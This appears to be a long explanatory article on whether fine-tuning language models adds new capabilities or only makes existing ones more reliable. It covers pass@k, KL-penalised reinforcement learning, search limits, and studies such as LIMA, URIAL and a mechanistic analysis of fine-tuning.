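# Does fine-tuning make an AI model more capable, or only more usable?

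## What do fine-tuning, capability and usefulness mean here?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the raw model into an assistant that answers questions, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps, or an agent that operates software. The fine-tuned model usually scores higher on tests than the raw one did. Some researchers take the higher score to mean that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already had and makes them more reliable. Others think fine-tuning can add abilities the model lacked.

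Two people can agree on every measurement of a fine-tuned model and still disagree about whether fine-tuning made it more capable. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of a set of programming tasks, and solves 30% of them before fine-tuning and 60% after. One observer concludes that the model can now do twice as much. Another replies that the original model might also have solved the extra tasks if given ten attempts at each. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two figures to show that single-attempt scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone deciding whether to buy the product may not care which observer is right, because neither has said whether it saves any work.

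### The training stages

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. The right answer is whichever token came next in the original text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of AI capabilities and risks, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. If a user types a question, a base model continues the text, and the continuation may be an answer or more questions of the same kind.

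Fine-tuning, also called "post-training", is any further training that changes a model's weights for a narrower purpose. There are three main kinds.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on example answers by raising the probability it gives to each one, token by token. Pretraining works in much the same way, but fine-tuning uses a smaller and more deliberately chosen collection. The examples can come from people, a stronger model, or the model's own best attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that the method does not determine how much new information the examples carry, so we can infer little from the label "imitation" about what a model might gain.

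**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) trains a model to give answers people prefer. In all reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF, people compare answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. That prediction is the score, so an answer can score well because it sounds right.

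**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (often RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it, the program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the code that the model wrote. This removes one component that the model could learn to exploit, but it only works for tasks that a program can check.

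Real pipelines are more complicated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, was trained. After pretraining, the developers put the model through a "mid-training" stage, training on longer documents, and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. They then made two versions of it. The version for following instructions went through more supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model), then training with checkable rewards. The reasoning version skipped the extra supervised fine-tuning.

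Strictly, a base model has had no fine-tuning, but some researchers use the term more loosely. The Olmo 3 account includes the first round of supervised fine-tuning in its "shared base". Zhai and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base model, although its developer had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. A comparison that starts from an already fine-tuned model measures only what the last stage of training added.

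### Answers as samples

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as a way of reshaping the probability distribution over answers. Training samples some answers from the model, scores them, adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely, and then samples again.

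Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, note that the standard way of turning a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every possible answer a probability above zero. If "can" means only that the probability is above zero, any model can write any program, and so can a machine that picks tokens at random. A claim about ability is therefore meaningful only with a limit on attempts, time and tools. Li and Liu call what a model can practically produce within such limits its "accessible support".

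### One bug, three questions

Suppose an online shop's checkout charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. A programmer gives a model the bug report and the code and asks for a patch. Automated tests then check whether the patch works.

*Capability* is what the model can do at all within a stated budget. For fixing a bug, the budget might be 64 attempts of ten minutes each, with permission to search the code and run it. The model is capable of fixing the bug if it produces a working patch within that budget. Tools matter as much as attempts. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director, which requires an agent to look up the director and then the nationality. More attempts do not help if the agent may search only once in each. A model that cannot run the program has the same problem with a bug whose cause shows only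 when the program runs.

*Reliability* is how often the model succeeds at something it is able to do, such as producing a working patch in 2 or 60 of every 100 attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. It also covers whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its record, and how much damage its failures do. The paper measures the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success in one attempt. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. If fine-tuning raised p on the checkout bug from 0.02 to 0.6, consistency would fall from 0.92 to 0.04, but most programmers would still prefer the new model.

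*Usefulness* is how much the finished product helps its users with their own tasks, after accounting for the effort of checking and correcting its output. Suppose the programmer needs 60 minutes to fix the bug by hand and 10 minutes to review a patch, and always spots a bad one. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the expected time is 10 minutes of review plus a 40% chance of doing the job by hand, or 34 minutes. With a model that succeeds 2% of the time, it is about 69 minutes, which is worse than having no model. If the code is unfamiliar and review takes 40 minutes, the expected time with the 60% model rises to 64 minutes. The model is no longer useful, though neither its capability nor its reliability has changed.

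Usefulness can also increase while p stays the same. Fine-tuning the model to explain its patch clearly might bring the review back down to 10 minutes. A better interface might do the same, because usefulness depends on the whole product, not only the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

How reliable a product needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* separates tools that assist a person, such as coding assistants, from systems that act alone in customer service or database management. Moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant, since someone reviews its work. For a system that acts alone, the tracker describes a 90% success rate as unacceptable if the failures are unpredictable.

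### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The usual way to study capability and reliability together is to let the model try more than once. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with a fixed chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k. Hence:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model passes on 2% of its attempts at the checkout bug (p = 0.02). The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so pass@64 is about 73%. The table compares this model with one that succeeds 60% of the time.

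| Attempts (k) | pass@k at p = 0.02 | pass@k at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 8 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The gap between the two models is very wide at eight attempts and almost gone at 256.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate from samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the standard method to the paper that introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attempts have to be separate draws from the model. Running one patch against 64 tests is still one attempt, and the formula doesn't apply if the second attempt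 can use the error messages from the first.

A high pass@k helps a user only if the good answer is easy to pick out. The shop has automatic tests, so 64 patches take little more than computing time. Without tests, the programmer would have to read 64 patches at ten minutes each, spending more than ten hours to avoid one hour of work. By contrast, pass^k measures consistency, as the chance that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, this is p^k, so the 60% model fixes the bug four times in a row only about 13% of the time.

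### Did the training add an ability?

Suppose fine-tuning raises p on the checkout bug from 0.02 to 0.6. Whether the model has gained an ability depends on what counts as having one, and researchers define that differently.

Kim and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's capability if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. By this standard, the model could already fix the bug at 0.02, so the training improved only its accuracy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes a problem as out of reach when p is below about 0.023 and as feasible when p is at least 0.125. By this definition, the same training moved the bug from out of reach to feasible, which counts as a new capability.

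Wang and colleagues get 0.125 from a budget of eight attempts, in which a model with p = 0.125 would average one success. Their lower cut-off comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/128, or 0.023. But a model below that cut-off would not necessarily fail all 128 attempts. A model with p = 0.02 would produce at least one working patch in 128 attempts about 92% of the time, yet the cut-off classes it as unable. Kim and colleagues' threshold avoids this oddity, but it can class a model as able even when it fails at least 49 times in 50.

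Zhai and colleagues define the boundary of a model's capability as what it can solve given unlimited attempts, but since nobody can run that many, they estimate it with 64. The checkout bug would fall inside the untrained model's estimated boundary in about 73% of such tests. In the other 27%, it would fall outside by chance, and training would appear to have created an ability.

It seems better to ask what a model can do within a stated number of attempts. Within eight attempts, the untrained model would probably fail and the trained one would almost certainly succeed, so a user with that budget has good reason to call this a new ability. Training made almost no difference to the chance of success within 256 attempts. The choice of definition matters much less when p starts at one in ten million, because the bug is then out of the untrained model's reach at both thresholds.

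### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A bug-fixing benchmark might contain several hundred bugs from real projects, each with tests that a correct patch must pass. The headline score is usually the average success rate, or the average of p over all the tasks. This is closest to a measure of reliability, but the average also includes tasks the model cannot do at all, which count as zeros.

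A single score can hide how consistently a model solves each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented model facing ten tasks. In one version, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it scores 60%. In another, it solves nine tasks on some of four attempts but no task on all four. This second version could also average 60% if it solved six of those tasks three times out of four and the other three twice out of four. Only repeated attempts would distinguish the two versions.

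Kim and colleagues point out that an average can rise even while capability shrinks. On a benchmark of two bugs, for example, training might change the chances of success from 0.5 and 0.02 to 0.9 and zero. The single-attempt score would rise from 26% to 45%, but pass@64 would drop from about 86% to 50%, because the model could no longer fix the second bug.

The score reflects little of a model's usefulness. The tests record whether a patch works, not how long a programmer spent reading it or whether the bug was worth fixing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how test results tend to overstate practical value, since tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Measuring usefulness requires studies that compare people doing their own work with and without the product, and count the time they spend fixing its mistakes.

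## Why might fine-tuning only reweight what a model can already do?

There is a mathematical reason to think that training with rewards cannot take a model far beyond what its base model already produces. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from the base model, which can keep very rare answers rare even if training works perfectly. The model also learns from its own attempts, so it can't be rewarded for an answer it doesn't produce.

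### Reward minus distance

For a given question, the base model gives answer y with probability p0(y). Fine-tuning replaces p0 with a new distribution, q. If high reward were the only aim, the best q would give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. To prevent this, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for how far q is from p0.

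The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one draws answers from the new model, works out how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the base model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It is large if the new model often gives answers that the base model almost never would. The training objective is then:

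average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the new model for moving away from the base model. A large β keeps the two models close, and a small β lets the new model move further away when that increases reward.

The best possible q follows in a few steps. Written as sums over all possible answers, where R(y) is the reward for answer y, the objective is:

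Σ q(y)·R(y) − β·Σ q(y)·ln[q(y) / p0(y)]

Since R(y) equals β·ln[exp(R(y)/β)], we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β·Σ q(y)·ln[q(y) / (p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β))]

The values of p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q*(y) = p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β·ln Z − β·KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when q equals q*.

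Perfect training would multiply the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it.

### A worked example

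Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for a correct answer is e^10, or about 22,000, and the factor for a wrong one is 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the base model is right once in 1,000 attempts, its odds are 1 to 999. After training they are about 22 to 1, or a 96% chance of success. If the base model is right once in a billion attempts, its chance after training is only about 0.002%.

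When fine-tuning penalizes a model for moving away from the base model, a model that is always right incurs a penalty of at least β·ln(1/c). Here c is the base model's chance of answering correctly and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, this minimum is 0.69 when c is 0.001, which is less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. When c is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.07, so the penalty for always being right exceeds the reward.

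These results depend heavily on β:

| Base model's chance of success | After ideal training, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% | 98.6% |

Li and Liu note that this kind of reweighting can make improvement look sudden. In the first row, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 13% to 96%.

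Some researchers also use penalties smaller than 0.1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with penalties of 0.04 and 0.001, although the 0.04 penalty applied to distance from a recent snapshot of the model in training, not from a fixed base model. At 0.001, the factor for a correct answer is e^1000, and the penalty barely restrains the model. With penalties this small, the formula alone gives little reason to expect a one-in-a-billion answer to stay rare.

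### What perfect training would preserve

As β shrinks towards zero, q* approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman (2026) calls the "filtered model" in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the base model can produce only two working patches for the checkout bug, one with probability 0.0006 and the other with probability 0.0004. The filtered model produces them 60% and 40% of the time. A programmer could get the same result by sampling patches from the base model until one passed the tests. Training would save about 1,000 attempts per patch, but it would not add any patch that the base model couldn't produce.

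This ideal kind of training would not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can never lower pass@k, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. But the paper also reports that models trained with checkable rewards had often lost access to more problems than they gained, so real training must depart from the ideal.

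Dymetman attributes the departure to rewards that are either 0 or 1. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many correct answers, so the objective has no single best solution. In theory, a small penalty makes the filtered model the best solution, but a real network may be unable to match it exactly. The objective then favours whichever reachable distribution is correct most often.

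Dymetman illustrates this with an invented question that has five possible answers, three of them correct. One distribution stays close to the filtered model's proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the second distribution scores higher on the objective. A network uses the same weights for every question, so concentrating on one way of answering could raise the average score while removing rare correct answers to other questions.

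### When every attempt fails

The formula describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. To get there, the model has to produce some correct answers during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for checkable rewards, draws several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score, so none is above the average. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the reasoning models of the French company Mistral AI, notes that such groups contribute nothing to training.

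Suppose the algorithm draws eight answers at a time. If the base model is right once in 1,000 attempts, about one group in 125 contains a correct answer. If it is right once in a billion attempts, about one group in 125 million does. A lower β does not help, because the reward for a correct answer has no effect until the model gives one.

Qu (*Primitives and Paths*, 2026) tested for this obstacle in three small language models. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit (dropping any carry). Qu trained each model until it could do both operations almost perfectly, but never showed it a problem that mixed them. The test problems required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each kind. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models solved any of 150 such problems in 64 attempts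 per problem.

Two of the models still scored zero after reinforcement learning, although they had every skill the task required. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to about 48%. Its training logs show that before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started.

Qu also showed the models 100 worked examples of mixed problems before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had failed to improve, then started reinforcement learning with a success rate of 6% and reached 45%. The task is artificial and the models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment distinguishes between having the parts of a solution and being able to find the whole solution.

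### How long could the search take?

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, March 2026) shows how severe this obstacle can become in a simplified language model, where training adjusts only the final layer and each question has exactly one correct answer. The paper counts reward queries, the times training checks whether an answer is correct. Its results apply to policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO.

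If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, one fine-tuning method can make the model reliable with a number of queries roughly proportional to 1/α. This is manageable when α is one in 1,000. But if the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and an answer 128 tokens long, there are 32^128 possible answers, a number with 193 digits, and in the worst case training has to search through a large share of them.

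Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove a matching lower bound, which means that in the worst case, no method that uses only the base model and a reward for the final answer does substantially better. The amount of work needed depends on the questions where the base model is weakest, so a good average score does not remove the problem. This shows that some tasks are this hard, but not that mathematics or programming problems usually are. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the settings of such results as "stylized" and lists when right-or-wrong rewards are enough as an open question.

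Rewarding each correct step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose fixing a bug takes five steps, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker could confirm each step before the model moved on, it would need about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in all. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, checking every token reduces the worst-case growth from k^N to roughly k × N. They also ran a synthetic experiment in which the base model had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success on 4 of 32 groups of questions. Training on final answers left all four at zero, while training on steps raised their average. However, someone has to supply a reliable checker for the steps, and a test suite usually checks only the finished patch.

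Weakening the KL penalty does not avoid the search either. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a lower bound on the number of answers that training must sample, again for a simplified model. In the hardest cases, the bound is roughly the smaller of e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward, and the "coverage coefficient", the largest factor by which the ideal solution raises the probability of any answer. With a weak penalty (β = 0.04), the ideal solution to the one-in-a-billion question is right 98.6% of the time, but its coverage coefficient is about a billion, so finding it could still take about a billion samples.

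### Accessible support

Li and Liu use "accessible support" to mean the behaviour a model can practically produce within given limits, a definition that covers both the penalty and the search. They divide fine-tuning into four regimes by where the desired behaviour lies relative to this support.

In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour readily, and the training examples or preferences cover it well. A model that can already fix the checkout bug might learn to fix it more consistently and format the patch correctly. In *tail reweighting*, the base model produces a working patch only once in several hundred attempts, and training makes working patches common.

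*Barrier-crossing discovery* involves a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. The model might need to reproduce the fault, trace it to another part of the program and then change both parts together. Training therefore has to change how the model generates attempts, for example by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding intermediate steps or letting the model run the code. Li and Liu count this as capability creation. Finally, in the *unsupported* regime, the model has no practical way to produce the behaviour. The fix might depend on an undocumented rule in a private payment system. Rewards and existing examples can't help until someone supplies the missing information or gives the model a way to find it.

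The boundaries between these regimes depend on the budget, so the same model can fall into different ones. Li and Liu acknowledge this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single agreed measure. The regimes are still useful for asking what caused an improvement.

Whether a method is called supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not settle which regime applies, although people often think of the first as imitation and the second as discovery. Suppose developers sample answers from the base model, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. This is supervised training, but its target is the filtered model, which is also the target of reinforcement learning with a very small KL penalty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows how to weight such samples so that supervised training has exactly the same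 target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Li and Liu argue that comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on ordinary examples can be misleading. If reinforcement learning does better, that may be because a checker picked out rare successes. A fairer comparison would give the supervised method answers selected by the same checker. Reinforcement learning can also help create capabilities, but Li and Liu attribute this to the search, tools or new information that accompany the reward.

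### Does real training fit the argument?

Almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so saying an answer was "already there" means little unless we specify how many samples the model is allowed. Sampling also cannot show that an answer was absent. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 0.04%. The true figure could be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, which would have very different consequences for training.

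For a user who can run only a fixed number of attempts, reweighting can also create an ability. In the worked example with β at 0.1, it raises the chance of success on each attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 18%. A programmer who runs 64 attempts would then go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Training can do this because developers can run far more attempts during training than a user can afterwards.

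Another difficulty is that many developers use little or no KL penalty. The Magistral developers removed it, saying that the model moved far from its starting point anyway and that the penalty did not justify the extra computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that a weak penalty or none could improve results in mathematics. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero, following other recent work. Without the penalty, the formula no longer limits how far training can raise the probability of a rare answer, though the search problem remains because the model still has to find that answer.

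Training on a model's own attempts may also keep it fairly close to the base model, even without a KL penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with right-or-wrong rewards and no such penalty. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but lost more of the model's earlier abilities. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can move it toward answers far from its own. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the smaller loss of earlier abilities to training on the model's own answers, not to the KL penalty.

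This partly rescues the argument, but the evidence is about relative distance. Reinforcement learning may find a solution closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does and still end up far from it after extended training, as the Magistral developers observed. Some methods also change the model from which that distance is measured. ProRL, a long training procedure whose models Wu and colleagues tested, periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a more recent version. With β at 0.1, one round of ideal training raises a one-in-a-billion chance of success to 0.002%. A second round, measured from the new reference, would raise it to about 33%, and a third to over 99.9%. The penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change, provided that training finds enough successes in each round.

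The formula also treats each question separately, while a real model can apply what it learns from one question to another. Training on easier questions can therefore make a harder one solvable. In Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B had solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but a few successes on other problems were enough to start an improvement that carried over to them. This does not always happen. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's synthetic experiment, the model improved on many questions, but the four hardest groups remained at zero.

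A model doesn't have to find an answer itself if it is trained on demonstrations from elsewhere, which can include solutions the base model would never have found. Li and Liu show that this supervised training fits the same formula if we treat the demonstrations as a reward that depends on how much more common an answer is in the demonstrations than in the base model's output. As the base model's probability for a demonstrated answer approaches zero, the implied reward grows without limit, and Li and Liu take this as the point where reweighting stops being a useful description.

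## How much of an assistant is already present in the base model?

Example answers can in principle teach a model things it would never have found by itself, but a base model needs surprisingly few of them to become a chat assistant. In 2023, researchers produced one by training on 1,000 examples, and later that year by putting three examples in the prompt, with no training. These results suggest that much of the assistant is already in the base model. The evidence from mathematics is more mixed, because a model can learn to lay out a solution long before it gets the answer right.

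### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, fine-tuning it to act as an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

To test this, they fine-tuned a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a creative-writing forum on Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

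Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. For each pair of answers, they chose the better one or called a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with the human-feedback method used for InstructGPT.

The 43% includes ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA and GPT-4 started from different base models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it from the same base model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers, so training on 52 times as many examples had not produced a better assistant.

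Each model gave only one answer per prompt, so the test did not measure reliability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak response. The test did not measure capability either, because a wrong answer can still win on tone and layout.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, one fine-tuned model copied ChatGPT's format of an overview followed by a list of differences, but the content was entirely wrong.

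Broad imitation taught the models ChatGPT's style without adding to their abilities, as the hypothesis predicts. But this result also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, because it means that a high rating from crowd workers is a poor measure of what a model can do.

A smaller experiment in *LIMA* may be more persuasive. None of the model's 1,000 training examples contained a conversation of several turns, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when its developers tested it in conversation. After they added 30 example conversations to the training set, the new model failed on only 1 of 46 turns. The 30 examples probably brought out something the model had already learned, rather than teaching it how conversation works. However, the test covered only ten conversations, and the researchers did the grading themselves.

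### Making an assistant with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compared a fine-tuned model, Llama-2-chat, with its base model on 1,000 prompts. At each position in the chat model's answers, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%.

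Most of the remaining differences involved style words such as "Thank" and "However", or the language of refusals and safety warnings. These differences were most common near the start of an answer. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could complete a fluent and correct answer on its own.

These percentages overstate the similarity in one respect. The base model always continued text that the fine-tuned model had written, so we can't tell from the test whether it would have started a good answer itself, only that it could continue one. The percentages also give every token equal weight. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, which is 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token answer, and one of those could be the digit that makes a calculation right or wrong.

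Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without fine-tuning. Their prompt, called URIAL, contained a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three example questions with carefully styled answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. The Llama-2-7B base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its fine-tuned version. Another base model, Mistral-7B, scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of its official fine-tuned version. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require fine-tuning.

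The results looked weaker on a wider range of models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and a model grades both answers out of 10. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released publicly.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
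|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base models came fairly close to the fine-tuned versions on first answers but did much worse on follow-ups, partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the fine-tuned version. Scores also rose with more single-question examples, but levelled off after 10 to 30.

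Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL helped less than it had seemed to. With no examples, a version of the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on first answers when the software always picked the most probable token, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. When the software picked tokens more randomly, the base model's answers got much worse, while the fine-tuned model's stayed good. The base model's most probable answer was already reasonable, but much of the probability lay on worse answers. In this case, fine-tuning mainly improved reliability, by moving that probability to better answers.

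*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models. A small fine-tuned model supplied a few stylistic tokens to a base model with 70 billion weights, and these were enough to reduce the larger model's output to the narrow range typical of fine-tuned models.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, offers one explanation for why so little is needed. It suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A prompt with three sample answers could then work like the opening of a story, by establishing who is speaking.

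Some base models may behave like assistants because they have already seen a good deal of assistant text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. If chatbot answers were common in the pretraining data, prompting would show how easily a model can recall that style, but not that ordinary human writing was enough to produce it.

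### Wrappers over surviving abilities

Experiments on chat models don't settle whether an ability that seems to vanish after fine-tuning is gone or is still present in the network but unused. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this question in small models whose abilities they could control.

In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often a particular letter occurred in a string. It had a lot of practice with the letter *a* and, in one version, almost none with *b*. Fine-tuning then trained it only to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could take the shortcut of counting the *a*s and adding one.

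After this fine-tuning, the model did badly when asked to count *a*. Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose removal would best restore the old skill. Where fine-tuning had used a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back, and accuracy on *b* fell. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the model's internal activity, and it could usually still recover the number of *a*s. Fine-tuning had apparently left the old computation in place and added a small adjustment, which the researchers call a "wrapper".

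They also tried "reverse fine-tuning", which means training the fine-tuned model on the original task again. If pretraining had included enough practice with *b*, then after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on *b* the model relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. If pretraining had included almost none, relearning took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the model that took 3,000 steps had a modest advantage.

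Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. In one version, only 12% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist. After 300 steps of further fine-tuning to bring twists back, 81% did. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 44% after the same 300 steps.

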